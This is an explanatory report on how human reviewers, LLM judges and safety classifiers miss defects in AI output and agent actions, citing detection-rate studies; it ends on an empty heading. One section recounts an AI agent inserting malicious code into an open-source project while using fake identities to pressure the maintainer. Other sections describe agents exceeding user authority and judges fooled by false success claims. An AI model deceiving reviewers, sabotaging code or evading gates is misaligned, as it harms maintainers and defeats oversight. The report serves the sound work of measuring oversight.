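*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave only partial protection against wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from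 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In the heart-sound trial, experience made no measurable difference, though nearly half the participants had no professional experience.

To look for an effect of training, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Each person had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the person could switch. On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%.

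Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Everyone had answered before seeing the advice, so deciding first did not eliminate the error either.

The lower rate among cadets could reflect better judgement of advice or just a greater reluctance to switch. Cadets changed their answers less often in every condition, whether the advice came from an AI or a person. They did respond to information about the adviser's quality, switching in 8.5% of trials when told that it had extensive testing and training and in 4.6% when told that these were still under way. However, they were responding to a description of the adviser, which could be wrong.

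Kahn and colleagues also counted rejections of correct advice, reporting them in about 45% of trials in both groups. Only about half of the advice was correct, so this would mean that people rejected nine-tenths of the correct advice. The count therefore probably includes people who were already right and had nothing to change, and it cannot show whether cadets were better at telling good advice from bad. The groups also differed in more than training. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. They acknowledge that they have not proved that training caused the difference.

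Much of the error may not have been specific to automation, since people may defer to a confident colleague almost as readily as to a machine. Members of the public switched in 12.1% of trials with AI advice and 11.1% with advice from a human analyst. For cadets, the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%.

### How developers review agents' work

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched an agent while it worked. They mostly checked its work afterwards, when they often faced a lot of code that they had not written and did not know well. If they asked the agent for a correction, they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too.

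To cope, the developers used substitutes for reading the code. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. When the programming language or library was unfamiliar, several simply trusted the agent. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed.

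These shortcuts save time, but human approval adds little when it relies on some of them. If the pipeline already rejects every change that fails its tests, an engineer who approves because the tests passed adds as little as the one who copied Checker A's verdicts. An engineer who approves based on the plan can catch a bad design but will miss a faulty implementation of a good one.

Some participants reviewed more carefully. One read and approved every line in serious engineering work, and another sometimes reviewed an agent's code more strictly than a person's. Scrutiny also varied with the stakes, and prototypes got the least. The study relies on what developers said about their own habits, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. It describes the shortcuts experienced users take but doesn't measure how many defects they miss.

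### A malicious change that people stopped

People sometimes catch a bad change even when its author is trying to deceive them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents on a hacking exercise with open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. The agent created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

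The maintainer had help from someone outside the project, whom Reuters (2026) identified as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas looking for software to contribute to. Demir found the proposed change to myNetwork, a network-scanning program, and posted a warning that it contained hidden malware. The agent replied that the change was harmless and used a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to agree with itself. Demir began to doubt his judgement, but he checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons".

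Demir had looked at the change himself and warned others about it before the maintainer decided. The agent used its second account to try to fake the kind of agreement that had reassured the developer who had two agents. Whether the maintainer would have refused without the warning is unknown. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. A detection rate cannot be estimated from one success, because malicious changes that maintainers miss do not produce such reports.

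### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

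These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for some systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and does not require companies to measure detection. It concerns what overseers are able to do, which can differ widely from what they catch. The testers in Anthropic's study could refuse any command, yet most approved the dangerous one. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, the columnist McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly how companies should comply or how anyone will enforce the duty. This opinion does not settle whether official guidance calls for measured detection or will do so.

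Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards that an organisation could measure. Oversight might count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. In the later blocks of the heart-sound trial, the physicians met the first standard because they corrected some of the AI's errors, but failed the second because they would have done better without its advice.

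## Language models as judges

An LLM judge does not tire by its hundredth item, but it can still approve most of the defective work it sees.

### How a judge is set up

Most LLM judges are ordinary language models given a prompt that contains instructions, a rubric that defines an acceptable item, the evidence to examine, a format for the verdict and sometimes a few worked examples. Jain and colleagues wrote a typical prompt for checking feedback on students' Python programs. It included the assignment, the faulty program, a corrected version, the test results and the feedback. They instructed the judge to find the student's mistakes and compare the program with the corrected version. For each line of feedback, the judge then had to return a short analysis and the label "valid" or "invalid", in a format that software could read.

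Any of these parts can make a judge lenient. A rubric may have a middle category that counts as a pass. The evidence may include the author's own account of the work, and the worked examples may show mostly good work.

A judge sometimes returns no usable verdict, so the pipeline needs a rule for those cases. In the Python study, 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unreadable, often because the judge had not reproduced the feedback line correctly. A pipeline that treats these as passes would approve all of those items, which may be worse than average. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tested judges on human rights violations, one model's safety filter blocked it from judging a disproportionate number of the responses that broke the standard.

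### High acceptance, weak rejection

The fourteen models in the Python study each wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs and then judged the feedback from all fourteen. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of them and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias".

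A judge exactly at those limits would have a detection rate of 25%, a false rejection rate of 4% and a J of 0.21. Its accuracy would be 90.7%, lower than the 92.5% it would get by approving everything. Its approval would lower the chance that a piece of feedback is invalid from 7.5% to only 6.0%.

The judges also tended to miss the same items. All fourteen unanimously recognised 58% of the valid feedback as valid, but only 2% of the invalid feedback as invalid. About a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by every judge.

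### Giving a minority the veto

If most judges are lenient, a majority vote will be lenient too. A majority vote of the fourteen judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four judges call it invalid. This raised the detection rate to 30.9% while accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback, for a J of 0.26. The majority vote's J was at most 0.19, since J cannot exceed the detection rate.

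The veto still approved more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback. No voting threshold can catch the quarter of it that every judge missed, and choosing four as the threshold required human labels. The veto is robust to missing verdicts because it counts only explicit objections. A similar rule, which required ten "valid" votes out of fourteen, did slightly worse because it counted every missing verdict against the item.

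A veto also rejects more good work. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three inexpensive judges graded 1,000 proofs. Requiring all three to pass a proof, instead of two, raised the share of passed proofs that were correct from about 74% to 86%. It also lowered the share of correct proofs that passed from 91% to 78%.

### Correcting the count

Sometimes an organisation needs to know only what share of a model's output is defective. If it knows a judge's error rates, it can rearrange the formula for the approval rate, a, to find the defect rate:

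q = (1 − f − a) / J

The judge with a J of 0.21 approves 94.4% of the feedback, which would suggest that 5.6% is invalid. Applying the formula gives the true figure of 7.5%.

Jain and colleagues apply the same idea to all the models at once. Their regression estimates the share of valid feedback from each of the fourteen models and two error rates for each of the fourteen judges, 42 unknowns in all. It fits these to the 196 observed approval rates, with a penalty for departing from human labels where they exist. Without any labels, the estimated share of valid feedback was off by as much as 15.8 percentage points, but with labels for five models, the average error for the sixth was 1.2 points.

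That test was easier than it sounds, because five of the six models gave valid feedback between 92.8% and 95.4% of the time. Guessing that each model's rate matched the average of the other five would have given a mean error of only 2.3 percentage points.

The correction also becomes less reliable as J approaches zero, which is when it is most needed. Because the formula divides by J, an error of one percentage point in the approval rate or the false rejection rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the estimated defect rate when J is 0.21. When J is zero, the formula is undefined.

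The regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same whichever model wrote the work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related method that can let the rates vary between kinds of output. Both methods correct the overall count, but neither identifies which approved items are defective, so the gate lets through as many defective items as before.

### Newer judges and harder cases

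Judges have improved since the Python study. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on records of AI agents using computers and phones. Each judge saw the task, the agent's written reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Three people had independently labelled each of the 1,019 records, and two senior reviewers had settled disagreements. The agents had failed in 57% of the records.

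The study also included a hard set of 284 records, drawn mostly from those on which the human labellers had disagreed. Many were failures that looked like successes. Treating a failed task as the defect, four of the judges had these rates:

| Judge | Full set: detection | Full set: false rejection | Full set: J | Hard set: detection | Hard set: false rejection | Hard set: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
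| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.9% | 8.9% | 0.80 | 69.7% | 30.2% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 87.9% | 13.2% | 0.75 | 64.6% | 57.0% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 3.2% | 0.66 | 17.2% | 9.3% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 54.9% | 0.9% | 0.54 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 0.00 |

The best judges did far better than those in the Python study, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. A judge with a respectable overall J can still give vacuous approvals on deceptive cases. Qwen3-VL-235B caught more than half of all failures, yet on the hard set it accepted failed and successful tasks at almost the same rate. GPT-5 and GPT-4o did equally poorly on that set, GPT-5 because it rejected most of the successes and GPT-4o because it accepted most of the failures.

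Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all 27 judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. These ratios depend partly on how many failures were in the test. Suppose Claude Opus 4.8 had the same error rates at a release gate where 2% of changes were defective. For every 1,000 changes, it would wrongly accept about 2 and wrongly reject about 87. A team could then conclude from complaints that the judge was too strict, even though it missed one defect in nine.

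The judges relied heavily on what the agent had written. When the researchers removed the agent's reasoning and the text of its actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points. Changing which screenshots the judge saw altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness. Sun and colleagues conclude that a confident claim of success at the end of a failed task can easily fool a judge. Because accuracy fell without the text, a judge still needs the record of what the agent did, but should check the agent's conclusions against it.

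Asking the judges for a grade instead of a pass or fail did not help. When they rated how well a successful agent's actions matched the instruction, they tended to give the top rating almost regardless of what the agent had done.

The weaker judges cost less, which gives organisations a reason to choose them. A single pass over the full set cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. The best judge costing under $3 was right on only 57% of the hard set, where rejecting everything would have scored about 70%. Sun and colleagues trained cheaper judges to catch false claims of success. The larger one had a J of 0.71 on the full set and 0.29 on the hard set, so training can reduce leniency without the cost of a frontier model.

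Most other recent results also show judges erring towards leniency. In *SLMJury* (2026), wrong acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the three best small judges' errors. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that a language model checking mathematics answers had a false acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false rejection rate of 16.2%. One exception in the same review is a specialised mathematics model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In *UDHRBench*, three judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the reverse. A team therefore cannot assume that its own judge is lenient without testing it.

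### How prompts and examples move the threshold

Two judges with similar accuracy can make very different mistakes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 judges, made by combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge compared an AI system's answers to 600 difficult questions with the verified answers. The judges' accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%.

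The researchers measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors that were wrong acceptances. On 124 items where nearly all the judges agreed, leniency ranged from 0% to 100% across the ten models. All 57 of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors on these items were wrong rejections, and all 27 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's were wrong acceptances.

That range is less informative than it looks. GPT-5.5 also scored 0%, but on just five errors. More importantly, the researchers used the judges' own majority verdict as the correct answer on these items. If GPT-5.6 Terra had spotted a flaw that the others missed, the researchers would have counted this as an error. The 47 most disputed items are better evidence because a person decided the correct answers. On those, leniency ranged from 60% to 97%, so every model leaned towards acceptance.

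The prompt also affected which errors the judges made. With a minimal instruction, 81.3% of errors were wrong acceptances. That share fell to 52.4% with a long prompt containing detailed principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. Out of some 12,000 verdicts, the long prompt prevented about 80 wrong acceptances but caused about 150 more wrong rejections, so overall accuracy fell slightly. The long prompt seems mostly to have raised the judges' threshold for acceptance. Reasoning effort made no measurable difference, but these judges were given the verified answer, which most release gates don't have.

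Worked examples can push a judge the other way. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model released in 2024, the task of comparing answers about videos with reference answers. The prompt contained four worked examples, and the researchers varied how many of them ended in acceptance. The answers under review stayed the same. Two people also labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, with another language model settling their disagreements. In the first dataset, this consensus accepted 56.5% of the answers. Its error counts give these rates for the judge:

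| Examples ending in acceptance | Judge's acceptance rate | Detection rate | False rejection rate | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 62% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| 2 of 4 (first set) | 55.5% | 54% | 37% | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| 2 of 4 (second set) | 55.0% | 62% | 32% | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 24% | 6% | 0.18 | 0.8 |

With three accepting examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human consensus in the first dataset and 19.5 points above it in the second. Its sensitivity (d′) stayed within the range for the other prompts in both datasets, so the examples seem to have made the judge more lenient without making it worse at telling good answers from bad.

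When most of the examples ended in rejection, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within two points of the human consensus, so these examples did not have the opposite effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that accepting examples reinforce a leaning the model already has, while rejecting examples must first overcome it, but they did not measure this directly. The evidence comes from one small model and one set of accepting examples. That set also contained a different mix of question types, though the researchers give good reasons why this is unlikely to explain so large a jump.

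The finding matters because people often choose good work to illustrate a task. The example in the Python study's prompt labels a line of feedback "valid", which may have added to the leniency measured there. Balancing the examples takes little effort but does not make a weak judge reliable. With balanced examples, this judge still missed between 38% and 46% of the wrong answers in the first dataset.

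### Two verifiers that approved everything

The clearest case of vacuous approval comes from computer networking. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents a system that decides whether AI agents have successfully changed a network's configuration. After each change, the system collects readings from the routers into a dossier. Fixed rules check the dossier, and a language model then checks whether the readings support the intended result. The system accepts the change only if the dossier passes both checks.

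To test the verifier, the researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered copies of each. One copy contained an outdated snapshot, and another attributed a reading to a command that the plan did not include. A third contained a reading that a later reading contradicted, and the last presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a router. All 24 altered dossiers passed the existing fixed rules, so only the verifier could stop them.

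Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, each judged every dossier three times without knowing which ones were altered. Both accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones. Their detection and false rejection rates were both zero, so J was zero for these defects. Each model's verdicts were the same across all three runs and matched the other model's, so consistency or agreement between judges does not show that they can tell sound dossiers from altered ones.

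The test used only 24 altered dossiers, all made from the same six originals. Even if the dossiers had been unrelated, a true detection rate of up to about 14% could have produced this result by chance, and the shared originals add more uncertainty. But an earlier experiment in the study also found no benefit from a verifier, since the system made the same decisions on 45 dossiers with and without one.

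Before the test, the researchers wrote a simple program to look for the four defects. It rejected all 24 altered dossiers and accepted all six sound ones. This shows that the dossiers contained enough information to reveal the defects, so the verifiers did not fail for lack of evidence. The result also supports the researchers' advice to use fixed rules for defects that an organisation can define precisely.

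The program's perfect score does not show that rules are better judges in general, because its authors knew which four defects they would plant and acknowledge that it recognises no others. They also hid the program from the verifiers, so the study does not show how well a language model would do if its prompt described the same four checks. Six sound dossiers are too few to establish that the program rarely rejects good ones.

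Strict rules often reject good work when the material is less tidy. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a rule for checking mathematics answers with a small LLM judge on 400 responses. They disagreed on 59, and each time the rule rejected an answer that the judge accepted. A comparison with a stronger judge showed that the rule was wrong in most disagreements of this kind, typically because it could not parse the form of a correct answer. The study also found that LLM judges give credit for unfinished work, so the rule was still useful.

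The same contrast appears when language models write the rules themselves. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write checking programs. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Language models can therefore write checking programs that are too strict, even though they can be too lenient when they give verdicts directly.

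### AI peer reviewers and the missing false rejection rate

AI systems that review scientific papers write comments instead of approving or rejecting, but an author or editor may still take the absence of a comment as approval. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve such systems by planting 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The errors ranged from typos and changed signs in equations to citations that reversed a paper's conclusion.

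Specialised training did not guarantee useful review. Two specialised systems built on small open models, OpenReviewer-8B and the PaperAudit-Bench detector, caught between 1.1% and 2.8% of the errors. They did hardly better in machine learning, the field they were trained for, and missed nearly all of even the most blatant errors. The other systems caught between 11% and 81%. The best were GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, which caught 61% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which caught 71% and 77% respectively.

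Detailed instructions also raised Claude Code's detection rate, from 29% with a one-sentence prompt to 61% in astrophysics and from 34% to 73% in machine learning, with the same model and tools. In the astrophysics runs, the agent with the short prompt only read the paper, while the one with detailed instructions wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the work. The share of its comments that were false also fell, so the improvement probably came from better checking, not just from making more complaints.

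Nobody can calculate J for these systems, because the study did not measure how often they reject sound work. The "false-positive rate" that Zubeldia and colleagues report is the share of a system's comments on the original papers that were wrong. Skepthical made 106 comments on the 15 original astrophysics papers, and only 2.8% were clearly false. Many of the others described real problems, so these papers were not sound items. The false-positive rate does not show how many good papers an editor would reject by rejecting every paper that received a comment.

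In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI review systems tested caught between 30 and 71 of them. Systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more, with the weakest making 125 comments across the ten papers and the best making 512. The study did not measure false alarms, as the paper acknowledges, so we can't tell how much of the difference reflects skill and how much reflects a lower threshold for commenting. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a missing statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

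A system that catches 71% of defects could have a J anywhere from 0.71, if it never rejects sound work, to −0.29, if it always does. The studies of Python feedback, computer use, video answers and network dossiers measured both how often defects were caught and how often sound work was rejected, so J can be calculated from their results. Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted both kinds of error, but their leniency figure is a share of errors, so J cannot be calculated from it alone.

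J can never exceed the detection rate, so a very low detection rate means a low J whatever the false rejection rate. The two specialised peer reviewers caught at most 2.8% of the planted errors, so their J for those errors was at most about 0.03.

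## Safety classifiers and automated gates

Many pipelines also contain a cheaper automatic gate, either a safety classifier (a model that labels content or actions as allowed or blocked) or a fixed rule that looks for patterns in text. Fatigue does not affect these gates. In Anthropic's tester study, the classifier that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands did as well late in a session as early on. But even a consistent gate can get worse at distinguishing safe from dangerous cases when something around it changes.

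### From a score to a verdict

A classifier usually gives each item a score and blocks the item if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 also blocks the items that score between 0.5 and 0.8, so neither the detection rate nor the false rejection rate can fall. Discrimination, J, improves only if the change blocks a larger additional share of the defective items than of the sound ones.

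*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma to gates that review an AI agent's actions before they take effect. For any given information about an action, each detection rate has a lowest achievable false rejection rate, and no combination of classifiers using the same information can do better. If safe and dangerous actions produce the same distribution of scores, the two rates are equal and J is zero at every threshold.

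Teams often choose a threshold by scoring a sample of known violations and finding the value that catches a target share of them, such as 95%. Ray shows that this catch rate is guaranteed in real use only if real violations are statistically interchangeable with those in the sample. If the scores separate violations from acceptable content poorly, the only threshold that meets the target may block everything.

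### A two-stage permission classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design of the auto mode classifier. Edits to files inside the project folder and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. A language model reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, using a prompt that lists more than twenty kinds of action to block.

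The model reviews these actions in two stages. In the first it answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, it examines the same input again and reasons before it decides. The gate blocks an action only if both stages object. Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
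|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage cannot catch actions that the first stage let through, so it can only increase the number of misses, but it removes about 95% of the false rejections. J for overeager actions hardly changes, from 0.85 to 0.83, but the gate becomes far less disruptive.

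The 17% estimate is rough because it is based on only 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier using adversarial testing, in which people look for attacks that get through.

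### When different items arrive

Gates often look safest when tested on items like those they were built for. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a layer of 174 text-matching rules and several LLM judges on 1,119 agent actions, mainly to see whether they missed the same ones. The rules missed 6.1% of the 344 actions they should have blocked in one collection and 52.9% of the 87 in another.

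The team that developed the rules also wrote the first collection. When a case exposed a gap, they added a rule and kept the case, so 6.1% is what remained after those fixes. The second collection covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud accounts and databases. Nobody had designed its actions to evade the rules, but J for them could be at most 0.47.

LLM judges also did badly on unfamiliar material. Yang ran the rules and three judges on 558 risky shell scripts that another team had collected. The rules let through 77% of them, and the judges let through between 60% and 73%. Every script was labeled "block", so these figures depend on whether all of them should have been blocked.

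Purpose-built safety classifiers have the same problem. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) compared several classifiers, including its own, on text from sources held out of training, and all of them did worse there.

In one test, Anthropic's permission classifier blocked authorized actions about as often as unauthorized ones. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests with clear aims but often vague limits, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" when some of the matching jobs were off limits. Of the resulting actions, 160 reached the classifier. It blocked 27 of the 91 that exceeded the user's authority (29.7%) and 22 of the 69 that did not (31.9%). J was −0.02, though with so few actions the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.15.

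The gate as a whole seems to have responded to how risky an action looked. On low-impact systems, it blocked 12% of unauthorised actions and 9% of authorised ones. On high-impact systems, it blocked 25% and 35%, respectively. It was stricter where mistakes would do more harm, but no better at detecting whether the user had given permission.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%. A language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Even so, the two studies suggest that this gate can have a J of about 0.8 on one kind of work and near zero on another.

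### When the evidence is missing

The classifier may have done badly on these requests partly because its input was incomplete. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the output of its tools from that input, so that neither the agent's arguments nor hostile text in a file can sway the verdict. As a result, if the user never named a particular job, the input doesn't show whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the removed output would often have included the list showing which jobs the user was allowed to cancel.

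In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it received the full record, so restoring all of it is not an obvious solution. Anthropic has since added selected facts instead. For example, the classifier is now shown whether a project contains unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

Evidence can also disappear by accident. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, studied a pipeline in which LLM judges look for mistakes in recordings of AI agents at work. The program that converted each recording into text for the judge copied the agent's messages but omitted its tool calls, the commands by which an agent acts. Most of the steps under review were tool calls with no message, so 53 of 60 were blank in the text the judge received.

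Nothing in the pipeline reported a problem. The files had been incomplete from the start, so each one still matched its hash, a short code that changes if the file does. Two separately written checking programs reported that the files met all ten requirements.

Some judges gave verdicts on the blank steps anyway. GPT-5.6 Luna marked 20 of the 26 wrong steps as errors, but also 22 of the 27 correct ones, for a J of −0.05. With the tool calls restored, it marked 20 of 30 wrong steps and 7 of 30 correct ones, for a J of 0.43. It could recognise some errors, but only when it could see the step. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, answered "cannot decide" at least once on every blank step.

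The researchers then tested the two checking programs on 38 deliberately broken cases. In 34 of these, the fault lay in something that both programs read. One program missed two of the 34 and the other missed one. Both missed a tool result with no matching call, because they checked that every call had a result but not that every result had a call. Each program raised an alarm on the rest, but one crashed or named a different fault in nine cases, and the other did so in three.

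Both programs were supposed to verify the copies of the files that the judge would read, but neither did, and their detection rates of 94% and 97% did not show this failure. One program ran before those copies existed. The other hashed text it had already loaded and compared the result with a hash of the same text, so the comparison could never fail. Approval from either program was therefore vacuous as evidence that the copies were unaltered.

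### When no verdict comes back

A gate sometimes times out, returns unreadable output, or refers an item to a person who never answers. A pipeline fails open if it then lets the item through, and fails closed if it blocks the item.

Suppose a share u of items gets no verdict, and sound and defective items are equally likely to be among them. The error rates then become:

| | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
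|---|---|---|
| Fails open | (1 − u)d | (1 − u)f |
| Fails closed | u + (1 − u)d | u + (1 − u)f |

Subtracting the second column from the first gives (1 − u)J in both rows, so the two policies lose the same amount of discrimination. If Checker A, with its 80% detection rate, returned no verdict on a tenth of changes, failing open would lower detection to 72%. Failing closed would raise detection to 82% but also raise false rejections from 1.4% to 11.3%. People complain about blocked work, so they would probably notice the extra false rejections quickly, but they might never notice the drop in detection.

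Failing open is worse when defective items are more likely than sound ones to get no verdict, as with the judge in *UDHRBench* whose own safety filter often stopped it from examining violations. Failing closed would catch many of those defective items.

Claude Code mostly fails closed. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, it denies an action if the classifier's reply is unreadable or the server's check times out. However, if the classifier is unavailable when a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) finishes, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work.

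A gate also needs a rule for repeated blocks. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who may by then be approving out of habit. An unattended run has nobody to ask, so the original design ended the run at that point. The current version blocks the action but lets the agent keep working, so it can try another route.

A checker that refers difficult cases to people can look much better than it is if nobody answers the referrals. One judge in Yang's study allowed 8 of 560 dangerous actions, a miss rate of 1.4%, and referred another 47 for human review. If nobody responds and those 47 actions go ahead, the miss rate is 9.8%. Five of the study's conclusions depended on whether a referral counted as a catch. A team therefore needs to know what happens to referred items before it can calculate the gate's detection rate.

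Some items never reach a checker because the pipeline approves them by default. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 93 of the 253 actions were file edits that skipped the classifier, and 51 of those edits were unauthorised. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because users can review and reverse them through version control. But when the usual command for deleting stored files was unavailable, the agent sometimes edited the file that listed them instead. The test environment kept such operational files inside the project, which may be less common in real environments.

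A pipeline can also keep running after one of its steps has detected a fault. Xia and colleagues ran 19 faults through their pipeline, with a recorder in place of the judge. When the pipeline continued after a failed step, altered or outdated files reached the recorder in 14 cases. Stopping after a failure dealt with 11 of the 19 faults. Checking the files again just before use dealt with four more, and a new check for unmatched tool results caught another three. The remaining fault was a leftover script that never ran.

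### When another model takes over

Organisations often use a judge or classifier hosted by another company, so the model can change without any change to their own software. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges and sent it the actions in 112 batches. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was a response field that named the model. A log without that field would have attributed every verdict to Claude Opus 5.

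The substitutions were also uneven. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the collection from unfamiliar areas, but only 32% of those in the collection used to tune the rules. Comparing the judge's performance on the two collections would therefore have partly meant comparing two models. Yang does not explain why the service switched.

Different versions of a model can have quite different error rates. In Yang's test, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms on 379 safe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms on the same test. J was 0.82 for Sonnet 5 and 0.76 for Sonnet 4.6, so neither was close to vacuous, but a team that switched from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 would see far fewer false alarms and more than four times as many misses.

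The version was not the only cause. An earlier set of verdicts, which the operator also recorded as Sonnet 4.6, contained 38 misses and only 6 false alarms. The instructions and the way of sending the actions had changed between the two runs. Recording a judge's version therefore helps to explain changes in its behaviour, but does not guarantee that the same version will behave the same way.

Replacing another part of the system can also make an unchanged classifier less accurate. Some classifiers work from embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents a text. If the language model changes, the same text produces different numbers. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by adding noise to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier received. The noise reduced the share of pairs in which the classifier scored a toxic comment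 higher than a harmless one from at least 85% to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 80%. Anyone monitoring only confidence could have thought the classifier was slightly weaker when it was useless.

The experiment probably exaggerates how fragile such classifiers are. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise that caused the collapse as a shift of about one degree, but their formula adds random noise separately to each of about 900 numbers, for a total shift of roughly 30 degrees. They also acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways. The safer conclusion is that a classifier can stay confident after it has lost the ability to tell classes apart, so a team needs to test it on labelled examples after each update.

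Anthropic has made a planned replacement of this kind in its permission classifier. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published the 17% miss rate, so the published rates describe that earlier system. Anthropic now lists Sonnet 5 as the default and may substitute another model if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. Users can check a debugging log to see which model reviewed a command, unless the server carried out the review.

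### Verifiers that were lenient from the start

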